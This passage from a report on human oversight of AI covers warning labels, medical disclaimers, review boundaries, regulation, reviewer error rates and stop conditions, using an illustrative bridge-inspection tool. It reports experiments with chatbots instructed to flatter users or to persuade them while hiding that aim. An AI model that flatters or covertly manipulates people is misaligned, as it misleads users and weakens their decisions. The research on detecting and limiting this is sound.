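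The general warning that AI systems can be wrong or biased had inconsistent effects. It cut errors substantially in experiment 2 but made no significant difference in experiment 3 while the AI was on. Warned people then made eight times as many errors on these samples as people who never had the AI. The AI helped with some other samples, but across all 60, the assisted groups got about 6% wrong, compared with about 3% for the unassisted group.

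After the AI was turned off in experiment 3, the unwarned group still made more errors than the group that had never used it, but the warned group no longer differed significantly from that group. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that a warning protects people from absorbing an AI's bias. The evidence is fairly weak because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

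In experiment 3, about 85% of the warned group and 81% of the unwarned group reported noticing errors in the AI's recommendations. Those who noticed errors put the error rate at about 20% on average, close to the true 17%. Yet both groups gave wrong answers on about a third of the samples affected by these errors. Participants knew roughly how often the AI failed, but they didn't always reject its advice when it was wrong.

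The task was also unusually easy, since anyone could compare the colours and people working alone rarely made mistakes. Someone checking for a faint crack or reading a difficult scan may need the tool more and be less able to correct it. We can't tell from these experiments whether a warning would help more or less in such cases.

### Distrusting a tool and following it anyway

A warning can lower people's opinion of a tool without reducing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters and agrees with its users even when they are wrong. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

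One group saw no label, while the others saw a banner throughout the conversation. The mildest banner stated only that the chatbot was AI and not human. A stronger one warned that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The strongest added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The two stronger labels reduced trust in the chatbot, made it seem less objective, and made people less likely to want to use it again. These effects were small, between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. But no label significantly changed how far people thought they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

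Ibrahim and colleagues can't rule out a small benefit. Their estimates are compatible with reductions of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in how far people thought they were in the right, and before the experiment they had set 0.15 as the smallest effect worth detecting. Still, the stronger labels would have looked successful in a survey that asked only about trust, so a deployer that wants to know whether a warning works has to measure what people decide.

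One proposed explanation is that the labels did not change users' feeling of being understood, and flattery may work through that feeling. The danger extends beyond personal disputes. An engineer who already believes a bridge is sound and asks a chatbot to confirm it may enjoy the agreement as much as anyone.

### Disclosing that a chatbot is trying to persuade

Two studies of political persuasion found that warnings can have large effects. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy, under instructions to use facts and evidence and to conceal its aim.

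People moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale with no disclosure, and 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. They moved only 6.3 points when the label was accompanied by a disclosure of the chatbot's purpose and instructions, including the order to hide that purpose.

The plain label probably failed because it told people nothing new. In every group, at least 98% knew they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and almost 30% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required chatbot developers to ensure that users know they are dealing with AI. Telling users may matter when they could mistake a chatbot for a person, but it did not make this chatbot less persuasive.

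*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found a similar reduction with a less detailed message. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some participants read a short warning before the conversation that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. The warnings cut persuasion by an estimated 48% across both experiments combined, without significantly reducing trust in generative AI as a whole.

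In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this made no significant difference. The general warning was already specific in that it described a motive and a method, unlike "AI can make mistakes".

The labels on the flattering chatbot also described what it might do, so a description alone isn't always enough. One possible reason for the different results is that the flattering chatbot told people what they wanted to hear, while the chatbots in Orchinik and Rand's experiments usually argued against people's existing views. That may have given people a reason to resist once they recognised the attempt to persuade them. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot argued for a randomly assigned policy regardless of people's existing views, and the researchers found no evidence that the effect of disclosing its purpose depended on people's initial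 support. Testing the explanation properly would require an experiment with both kinds of chatbot.

People can be less persuaded without judging the arguments any better. The political questions had no agreed right answer, so neither study can show whether people rejected the misleading arguments and kept the sound ones. People may also behave differently when they have money or safety at stake.

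The nearest equivalent for costly decisions is a conflict of interest. If the company that sells the bridge tool also repairs concrete, an engineer reading "repair needed" would want to know that. A bank could disclose that it told its investment chatbot to promote the bank's own funds. These disclosures would give users a reason to doubt a particular kind of advice, though the political experiments don't show how well they would work.

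### The decline of medical disclaimers

Disclaimers became less common in chatbots' medical answers while researchers were testing whether disclaimers work. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. They counted only disclaimers about the model's own limits, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice".

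By this count, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 12.4% in 2023, 7.5% in 2024 and 0.97% in 2025. The 2022 figure is an unreliable baseline because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers also report a fall for questions about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 1.05% figure is hard to reconcile with their 2025 results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers in 26% to 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image, and the four models they describe average about 10%.

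Even in 2022, disclaimers were often missing where the danger was greatest. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 81% of its answers about mental health, but to only 14% of those about emergencies and 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions.

Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, but *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) did. In Reis's study, four models each answered 227 real queries from patients with undiagnosed symptoms, and 97% of the 908 answers included advice to consult a professional. xAI's Grok 3 was tested in both studies. It gave no disclaimers in Sharma's study, but gave an explicit or urgent referral in 89% of its answers in Reis's.

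Some of the gap may come from differences between the two sets of questions, but much of it comes from the definition. "I am not a doctor" had nearly disappeared, while "see a doctor" was still common, at least for people describing symptoms. Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be different for current chatbots.

A referral probably does more to prevent wrong decisions than a disclaimer because it gives the patient something to do. All four models gave stronger referrals for more urgent symptoms, and at most about 10% of each model's urgent referrals went to patients whose symptoms doctors might leave to self-care.

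Ordinary referrals were much less selective. About a third of the queries were of low urgency, yet three of the models gave an explicit or urgent referral in 88% or 89% of their answers. Even if all the more urgent queries received a referral, about two-thirds of the low-urgency queries must have received one too. A patient who is told to see a doctor about every mild rash has little reason to take the advice seriously when a rash is dangerous.

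Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to how serious the case is. The experiments give little support for including one in every answer. If a fixed sentence rarely changes what people do, removing or restoring it is unlikely to change the number of wrong decisions much.

The loss may still matter for some people. Reis cites an experiment in which people who heard a disclaimer from a conversational assistant were more likely to contact a health professional, but also a study suggesting that disclaimers alone have little effect. Someone may also know that a chatbot is AI without knowing that no clinician has checked its answers. Saying so once, before the first medical answer, would inform them without repeating the warning so often that they learn to skip it.

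### Wording, timing and specificity

The best-supported wording gives people information they don't already have. Disclosing a hidden purpose halved persuasion, and giving an error rate reduced mistakes compared with saying nothing, but telling people that a chatbot is AI had no effect. A developer that gives an error rate may as well state it as the share of wrong readings, since this takes no extra effort and the results tend to favour it.

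Blanchard and colleagues find that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. They consider descriptions of where a tool tends to fail more promising. In one study they cite, such descriptions helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. They report that providing sources reduced reliance on incorrect answers, whereas explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. A link to the full-size photograph would therefore probably help an engineer more than a paragraph about why the tool found no crack.

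The evidence on timing is weaker because none of the experiments described here varied only when the warning appeared. The persuasion warnings that worked came before the conversation, and the banner that failed to curb flattery stayed on screen throughout, but those experiments differed in too many other ways to compare. The best argument for showing a warning beside the reading is practical, because the engineer has the photograph open and can check it at once.

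For use B, ordering a repair, the bridge tool could show a message only on shaded photographs: "In tests, the tool missed 6 of 40 serious cracks in shadow. Search the dark areas at full size." If 2,000 of the 10,000 photographs have shadows, the message appears on a fifth of the readings but covers 6 of the 10 missed cracks. Checking those photographs at two minutes each takes about 67 hours, instead of 333 hours for all 10,000. However, engineers may treat a reading without a message as safe, and the other 4 missed cracks are among those readings.

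The developer can only find out whether the message works by testing it on engineers. The developer could show the message to a randomly chosen half of them and mix in photographs of shaded cracks that the tool is known to miss. The software can record who opens the full-size image, who marks the crack and who changes the decision, so the developer can see at which step people stop.

Such a test needs about 390 wrong readings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share that engineers accept. It needs more if a few engineers supply most of the answers. A single road authority would struggle to collect that many, but a developer with 300 authorities as customers would need only about three from each.

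## Deciding which outputs a person must check

An engineer can ignore a message beside a shaded photograph, but a review boundary holds back the reading until a person has checked it. How many errors this prevents depends on how the person checks the reading.

Suppose the road authority runs the bridge tool on 25,000 photographs, of which 500 show a serious crack, and the tool misses 20 of the 500. (These figures are illustrative, like all the others about the tool.)

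| Arrangement | Serious cracks missed, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Engineer without the tool | 50 |
| Tool without an engineer | 20 |
| Tool, then an engineer who judges independently | 2 |
| Tool, then an engineer who tends to follow it | 12 |

An engineer who judges each photograph independently misses 10% of cracks, and so misses 2 of the 20 cracks that the tool missed. An engineer who tends to follow the tool overlooks 60% of those 20, or 12 cracks. The authority pays for a review in both cases, and its records look the same. Even 12 missed cracks is fewer than an engineer would miss without the tool, because this tool finds cracks better than the engineer does.

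The number of missed cracks is 2 only if the authority inspects every site where either the tool or the engineer reports a crack. If the engineer could dismiss the tool's reports just by looking at the photograph, an engineer who misses 10% of cracks would wrongly dismiss 48 of the 480 the tool found. The total missed would rise to 50, the same as without the tool. Inspecting after every disagreement means more site visits, so it suits decisions where a missed crack is worse than a false alarm.

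### Every output or a sample

Checking all 25,000 photographs at two minutes each takes about 833 hours. Checking only the "crack" readings is far quicker and removes false alarms. But the 20 missed cracks are all among the "no crack" readings, so this review would find none of them.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar choice for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. Staff either reviewed only the cases that an AI system flagged, or could also pick unflagged cases for ordinary review. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing only flagged cases and 25 reached it with the combination. When it flagged all of them, the combination still did better, with 27 jurisdictions reaching the target compared with 21.

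Checking a random tenth of the bridge tool's "no crack" readings would take about 80 hours and cover, on average, 2 of the 20 missed cracks. This prevents few errors, but it can show that the tool has become much worse. Checking the most doubtful photographs prevents more errors. If a fifth of the photographs are shaded and these contain six in ten of the missed cracks, as in the earlier example, the authority could check all 5,000 shaded photographs in 167 hours and cover 12 of the 20. It should still sample the rest at random, because a targeted check covers only known weaknesses.

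### Before or after anyone acts

A check can prevent harm only if it happens before anyone acts on the output. A later check can only limit the harm, which is enough in use A, sorting an archive, because staff can correct a folder at any time. In use B, ordering a repair, a person must check the output first because the authority can't recover its money once a contractor has broken up sound concrete.

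Harm can also occur before the final decision. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) mentions systems that select people for arrest and search. An officer may release someone after properly reviewing the case, but by then the police have already detained them.

In use C, deciding whether a bridge stays open, traffic keeps crossing while the tool's reading awaits review. If the review takes three weeks, drivers spend three weeks on a bridge that nobody has checked. The review therefore needs a deadline and a default, such as a weight limit, that takes effect if the reviewer misses the deadline.

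### One reviewer or two

If a second engineer also judges independently and misses 10%, the number of missed cracks falls from 2 to an average of 0.2. In practice, some cracks are hard for anyone to see, so the second engineer may miss more than 10% of the cracks the first one missed. If the second engineer misses half of them, 1 crack remains.

Two engineers who both tend to follow the tool would miss at least 7 of 20 errors (20 × 0.6 × 0.6), which is more than a single independent engineer would miss. A second reviewer who can see the first one's signature may also defer to the first reviewer. An authority with a limited budget should therefore make one review independent before it pays for two.

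It also has to set out which decisions need two people to agree. For use C, both engineers should have to pass the photograph as sound, but either one should be able to call for an inspection. If both had to report a crack before anyone inspected the bridge, adding the second engineer would make a missed crack more likely.

### Whether the reviewer sees the tool's answer first

An experiment published by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023 suggests that seeing the answer first can have a large effect. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

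| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions, so the 60% in the bridge example is not extreme. The comparison may overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, since correct ones could have raised the scores in the middle column above what the radiologists would have scored alone.

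To counter automation bias, reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the tool's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists this as a known countermeasure, along with showing a range instead of a single value. But the engineer then has to search every photograph from scratch, which removes most of the time saved by the tool. The extra time is justified in use C, but for the archive it would leave the authority little reason to use the tool.

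### What a real check needs

A reviewer needs the underlying evidence, the competence to judge it, enough time and the authority to reject the output. Reviewers of government systems have often lacked at least one of these. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could officially override it. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, they had heavy workloads and too little training, and the system presented its results in a form that was hard to assess. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides.

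For the bridge tool, the evidence a checker needs is the full-size photograph, preferably with one from the previous inspection. A competent checker can recognise a crack without the tool's help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often.

Before deciding which outputs a person must check, a deployer can work out whether its reviewers have enough time. An engineer who spends two minutes on each photograph can check 240 in an eight-hour day. If the authority sends 960, the engineer has 30 seconds for each, and the authority would do better to send fewer and have them checked properly. A more accurate tool doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an agency receives three times as many applications because developers use AI,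 while better screening halves its mistakes per application. The agency still approves 50% more harmful applications than before (3 × 0.5 = 1.5).

A 2026 US strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Press reports citing US officials listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Palantir, whose AI-enabled Maven system helped the US military strike targets in that war, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike by 26 November 2026.

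A reviewer's authority to refuse an output has to exist in practice as well as in the formal rules. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but managers set volume targets, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that many employees processed them without a proper review. The EDPS therefore includes suitable intentions on the reviewer's part among its conditions for effective oversight.

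### Software that clinicians can check for themselves

In the US, whether a clinician can really check a recommendation helps to determine whether the FDA regulates the software behind it. Clinical decision support software gives health professionals information or recommendations about patients. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, such software is not a medical device if it meets all four criteria in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 29 January:

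1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
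4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, and not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

Software that fails any of the four criteria is a device, and its developer may need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it. In effect, the law lets a clinician's review replace some of the FDA's review.

The first criterion applies no matter how easy the output is to check. Software that marks a suspicious spot on an X-ray is a device even if any radiologist could confirm the spot in seconds. The bridge tool would also be a device if it analyzed medical scans instead of concrete.

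The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the intended users and patients, listing the inputs, and describing in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The output should show any missing data and the relevant facts about the patient. The FDA also wants the most important information to come first, since a clinician can overlook a vital detail in a long document.

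Two of the FDA's examples show how much detail this takes. One program ranks chemotherapy drugs using published studies. It identifies the full study reports, summarises their strengths, and points out which studies best match the patient. The other ranks depression treatments in much the same way, but doesn't make the full reports available or show which studies match. Only the chemotherapy program can meet the fourth criterion, although the two programs' rankings might be equally accurate.

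### Time-critical decisions and automation bias

The FDA considers that software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" does not meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble can fall outside device regulation, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours can't. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is also regulated as a device.

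The guidance gives no number of hours or minutes for what counts as time-critical. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) records officials saying at a public meeting in March that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours fails, and that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the uncertainty about the term dates from the 2022 version.

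Law firms and legal publishers disagreed about how much the FDA changed in January. In 2022, it treated time-critical decisions under the third criterion. *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, an article on JD Supra, says the FDA dropped time pressure and automation bias from its assessment of whether software supports a professional, which would allow more uses without regulation. Covington concludes that the overall approach to time-critical software has not changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) says the analysis is spread across the third and fourth criteria.

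The guidance supports Covington's reading. The FDA moved both subjects to the fourth criterion, but software has to meet all four, so the move doesn't help a time-critical tool. Cooley's reading of 20 January had some basis, because the 6 January version still mentioned time-critical decisions under the third criterion. The National Law Review suspected that this was an oversight, and the FDA deleted the reference in the 29 January version. Some of the examples still give time pressure as a reason that software fails "Criterion 3 or 4", but officials confirmed in March that time pressure now counts only under the fourth.

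The FDA links time pressure to automation bias because a professional who must act urgently has too little time to consider other information and so relies more on the software's suggestion.

A more significant change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list. The FDA still considers that such software fails the third criterion, but it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Developers therefore do not have to pad a list with bad options, but the clinician has no alternatives on screen to compare. The National Law Review points out that the FDA has not explained how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

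The fourth criterion concerns what the developer intends, and a developer can largely meet it by providing the right information. Meeting it does not show that clinicians will catch wrong recommendations. The FDA says some developers may need usability tests, but the officials in March had no specific tests to recommend. They also said that software built on a large language model could meet the criterion if it sufficiently enabled independent review.

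### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's human oversight requirements cover high-risk systems in every field but will not apply before December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The developer builds the measures into the system where technically feasible, specifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both.

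As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.

They must also be able to interrupt it. The list covers most of what a reviewer needs, but it omits time and does not require anyone to check every output. The duty to keep people aware of automation bias may achieve little on its own. In the experiments on warnings, most participants noticed that the AI made errors, and many still followed it.

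Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, has a stricter rule. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If each person wrongly confirms one in ten false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in a hundred. Two checkers will also reject more true matches than one would, but this is reasonable when a false match could lead to an innocent person's arrest.

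The rule is weaker than it first appears. The system's own operator can be one of the two people, according to Recital 73 of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The requirement also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a false match in these fields can do great harm.

### How often people catch AI errors

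Reviewers in several recent studies caught far fewer errors than the independent bridge engineer, who catches nine in ten. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that Biro and colleagues (2025) planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians missed factual errors and omissions at about the same rate.

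In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct outputs. They were better at spotting false positives (51%) than false negatives (40%). Spotting an error did little to change their own ratings. They revised 21% of these after seeing a wrong output and 17% after seeing a correct one.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) counted mistakes in live experiments run by a lead AI agent and several supporting agents. The human detected only 12% of the supporting agents' errors in each of two experiments and 26% in a third. Some catches were still valuable. For example, the human noticed that measurements stayed on a 0.05-millimetre grid although the setting allowed 0.01-millimetre steps, and an agent then found and corrected the fault.

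In a randomised trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of an AI model's responses. They usually caught such statements, and assessments made with the model had fewer errors overall than those made without it. But the 6.5% figure comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it may omit false statements they didn't notice.

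*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Only 3.9% of the cadets' decisions and 9.0% of the public's showed automation bias, and both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. The experiment covered only cases where people followed incorrect information. It did not cover cases where people failed to act because the system gave no prompt, which are closer to that of an engineer who moves on after a tool reports "no crack".

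The choice of participants may explain some of the variation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that several of the studies reporting automation bias used online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker where experts did tasks similar to their own work. The mammogram experiment is a serious exception, because radiologists followed wrong suggestions even on a familiar task. A deployer can't safely assume that its own reviewers will catch errors at the rate reported in someone else's study.

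### What helps reviewers catch more

Making corrections easier is a simple way to improve human checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. Participants corrected fewer errors when correcting took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. If engineers must fill in a form to reject a bridge reading but can accept it with one click, the authority is encouraging them to accept it.

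A better display does not necessarily improve people's judgement. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested ways of presenting the work of an AI agent that uses a computer. An interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, described by the EDPS, simple explanations attached to wrong recommendations made the clinicians less accurate at choosing antidepressants.

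Reviewers also find it harder to stay alert as errors become rarer. About one in every 1,200 of the bridge tool's "no crack" readings is wrong, so an engineer who spends two minutes checking each reading would come across a missed crack about once every 40 hours. If the developer halved the miss rate, that would become once every 80 hours, or two working weeks. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so a highly accurate tool can take more effort to check well. Mixing in photographs of known cracks gives the engineer something to find more often.

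*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends asking reviewers to give reasons when they agree with a system, and auditing a sample of those agreements. Many organisations ask for reasons only when someone disagrees, which makes agreeing quicker.

If another AI model does the checking, it may miss omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that models checking AI-written clinical notes were much worse at noticing what a note had left out than at judging what it contained. The paper tested five kinds of remedy, including taking several votes and using different prompts, but none made omission detection good enough to use.

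### Does human review make flawed tools acceptable?

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, people can't reliably do the checking that the policies require. Second, the policies lead people to believe that someone will catch the errors, which legitimises tools that a government should not have adopted and makes it easier for agencies and vendors to avoid blame.

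The bridge example shows how this could happen. Suppose a much worse tool misses 200 of the 500 serious cracks. If the authority assumes that its engineers will catch 90% of those, it expects to miss only 20 cracks, compared with 50 without the tool, so it buys the tool. But if the engineers overlook 60% of the cracks the tool misses, the authority misses 120, more than it would have missed without the tool. At that rate of oversight, buying the tool reduces the number of missed cracks only if the tool misses less than about 17% of serious cracks (10% ÷ 60%).

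Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human review works. The public could then review and approve the plan democratically.

Human review sometimes works. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions child welfare experts in the UK who corrected errors in algorithmic advice, and the cardiology trial is another example. But these cases don't justify relying on review that nobody has tested.

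Another reply is that weak review is better than none. With the original bridge tool, even the engineer who tends to follow it reduces the missed cracks from 20 to 12. That is a good reason to keep a reviewer once the authority has decided to use the tool. But Green's objection is about the decision to adopt it. In making that decision, the authority should compare the tool and its real reviewers with the existing way of working.

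The EDPS accepts that human oversight is often symbolic and can't make up for a defective system, but it argues that better information, time, authority and working conditions can make oversight effective. An experiment by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) suggests that this won't be easy. Human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI system as from one designed to be fair. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so giving them more time would probably not have been enough.

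The most useful reply is to test how well the review works. The Parliament Magazine article argues that the AI Act should require such tests, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers options from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer exists and has an override button, but measuring how many errors the reviewer catches requires an experiment. This largely agrees with Green's demand for evidence, and the remaining disagreement is over democratic approval. The case for such approval is stronger for a system that decides on disability benefits than for one that sorts photographs of concrete.

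### A review boundary for the bridge tool

The road authority could set its boundary as follows:

| | A: sorting an archive | B: ordering a repair | C: keeping a bridge open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs checked | 200 random photographs a year | Every "crack" reading that might lead to a repair | Every photograph that bears on the decision |
| Timing | After filing | Before the authority orders work | Within 24 hours |
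| Reviewers | One | One, at the site | Two, working separately |
| Tool's reading | Visible | Visible, with the crack marked | Hidden until both engineers record a judgement |
| After a disagreement | Refile the photograph | Postpone the repair and investigate | Inspect the bridge again, under a weight limit if necessary |

If 500 photographs a year are relevant to use C and two engineers each spend 20 minutes on every one, the work takes about 333 of the 400 hours in the earlier example, leaving about 67. The archive sample takes about 7 hours, and the site visits for use B are budgeted separately. In use C, the engineer still inspects the bridge in person, as the stated limits require.

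Before relying on this plan, the authority can add to the engineers' review 50 photographs of cracks that the tool missed and inspectors later confirmed. A supervisor keeps a list of these photographs so that nobody closes a bridge because of one. If the engineers find 45 of the cracks, their catch rate is close to the 90% the authority hoped for. If they find only 20, their true rate is probably between 28% and 54%, and the authority should change the review or keep the tool out of use C.

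## Setting the conditions under which the tool must stop

Reviewers check one output at a time, so they can easily miss that the tool has become worse. Suppose the lens on an inspection camera gets dirty on Monday and the bridge tool starts missing half the cracks. Each engineer sees only a few of the photographs, and by Friday the authority may have acted on a week of bad readings. A stop condition can halt the tool before anyone knows why it is failing.

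A usable stop condition has six parts, shown here with illustrative examples:

1. A measured quantity, such as the share of the day's photographs that are blurred.
2. A threshold, such as more than 5%.
3. An action, such as the software withholding all further readings.
4. A safe state, such as engineers examining the affected bridges themselves.
5. A person to inform, such as the duty engineer, with a named deputy.
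6. An authority to restart, such as the head of inspections, once the tool has passed a test with a clean lens.

The instruction "Stop if the readings seem unreliable" specifies an action but no quantity or threshold, so a busy team can always decide that the readings seem fine. If nobody has named the person who may restart the tool, that decision tends to fall to whoever most needs the readings.

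### When the tool should pass a case to a person

The smallest kind of stop is abstention. A simple cost comparison shows when the tool should abstain. Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, C the cost of acting on a wrong output, and R the cost of a review. Acting without a review costs p × C on average. A review costs R, assuming that it catches every error. The authority should therefore let the tool act without review only if

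p × C < R, or equivalently p < R ÷ C.

Suppose that a thorough review costs $200 and that errors in the three uses cost $50, $2 million and $200 million. (These figures are illustrative.)

| Use | Cost of an error | Highest tolerable error probability | Error-free test cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sorting an archive | $50 | No limit | None |
| B: ordering a repair | $2 million | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
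| C: keeping a bridge open | $200 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

Use A has no limit because even a certain error costs less than the review. If a quicker check, such as a two-minute look at an archive photograph, cost $3, the limit would be 6% ($3 ÷ $50), and the tool should send a reviewer any photograph it has more than a 6% chance of misfiling.

The last column shows how much testing is needed to establish that the tool meets the limit. If the true error probability is p, the chance that n independent test cases are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the error probability is below p, the developer needs about 3 ÷ p error-free cases, which brings that chance down to 5%. If the tool makes one error in the test, the developer needs about 4.7 ÷ p cases, or 47,000 for use B.

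A developer with many customers might manage a test of 30,000 cases, but not one of three million. If each authority has 500 photographs a year that bear on whether to keep a bridge open, one authority would need 6,000 years to collect three million, and 300 authorities together would need 20. Someone would also have to check every case against the actual concrete, and the developer would replace the software long before the test ended. A person must therefore always make the decision in use C.

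The current bridge tool would fail a shorter test. By the developer's figures, half of its "crack" readings and about one in 960 of its "no crack" readings are wrong. The tool could still act alone on a subset of easy photographs in use B if it could identify the ones where its probability of error is below 1 in 10,000. The developer would then need 30,000 error-free cases from that subset.

### What breaks the rule

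The rule depends on knowing p for the case at hand. A tool is well calibrated if about 1% of the readings to which it assigns a 1% chance of error are wrong, and likewise for other percentages. Suppose the bridge tool gives a 1 in 20,000 chance of error for a repair, but such readings are wrong once in 500. Skipping the review then saves $200 but costs $4,000 on average. Poor calibration is hard to detect when the stated chance of error is this small, because checking an error rate of 1 in 20,000 takes about 60,000 cases.

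The rule also fails on unfamiliar inputs, such as a photograph of a steel girder, because the measured error rates don't apply to them. A separate program can compare each photograph with those in the test set and make the tool abstain if it differs too much. This program will also miss some unfamiliar photographs, particularly those that look ordinary, such as one of a wet surface that hides a crack.

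The rule also holds only if reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share c, a review is worth its cost only when c × p × C exceeds R. With an engineer who catches 40% of the tool's errors, the limit for use B rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 4,000. On cost alone, an authority with worse reviewers should therefore review less, but improving the review will usually be the better investment.

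A review also misses some errors. If one "no crack" reading in 960 is wrong and the reviewer catches nine in ten of those errors, about one reading in 9,600 is still wrong after review. If each of these errors costs $200 million, the average cost is about $21,000 per reading. The stated limits for use C therefore also require an engineer to inspect the bridge in person.

Finally, the calculation converts deaths into money and gives one loss of $200 million the same weight as four million losses of $50. An authority can reasonably be stricter about a collapse. The calculation also covers only one output at a time, but a dirty lens can spoil hundreds of readings together. Several industries have long required stops that halt the whole tool in response to such faults.

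### Nuclear plants and missing safeguards

A US nuclear reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which set out when the operator must shut the reactor down. The federal rule on their content appears in eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, from the online edition of US regulations. It includes three kinds of limit:

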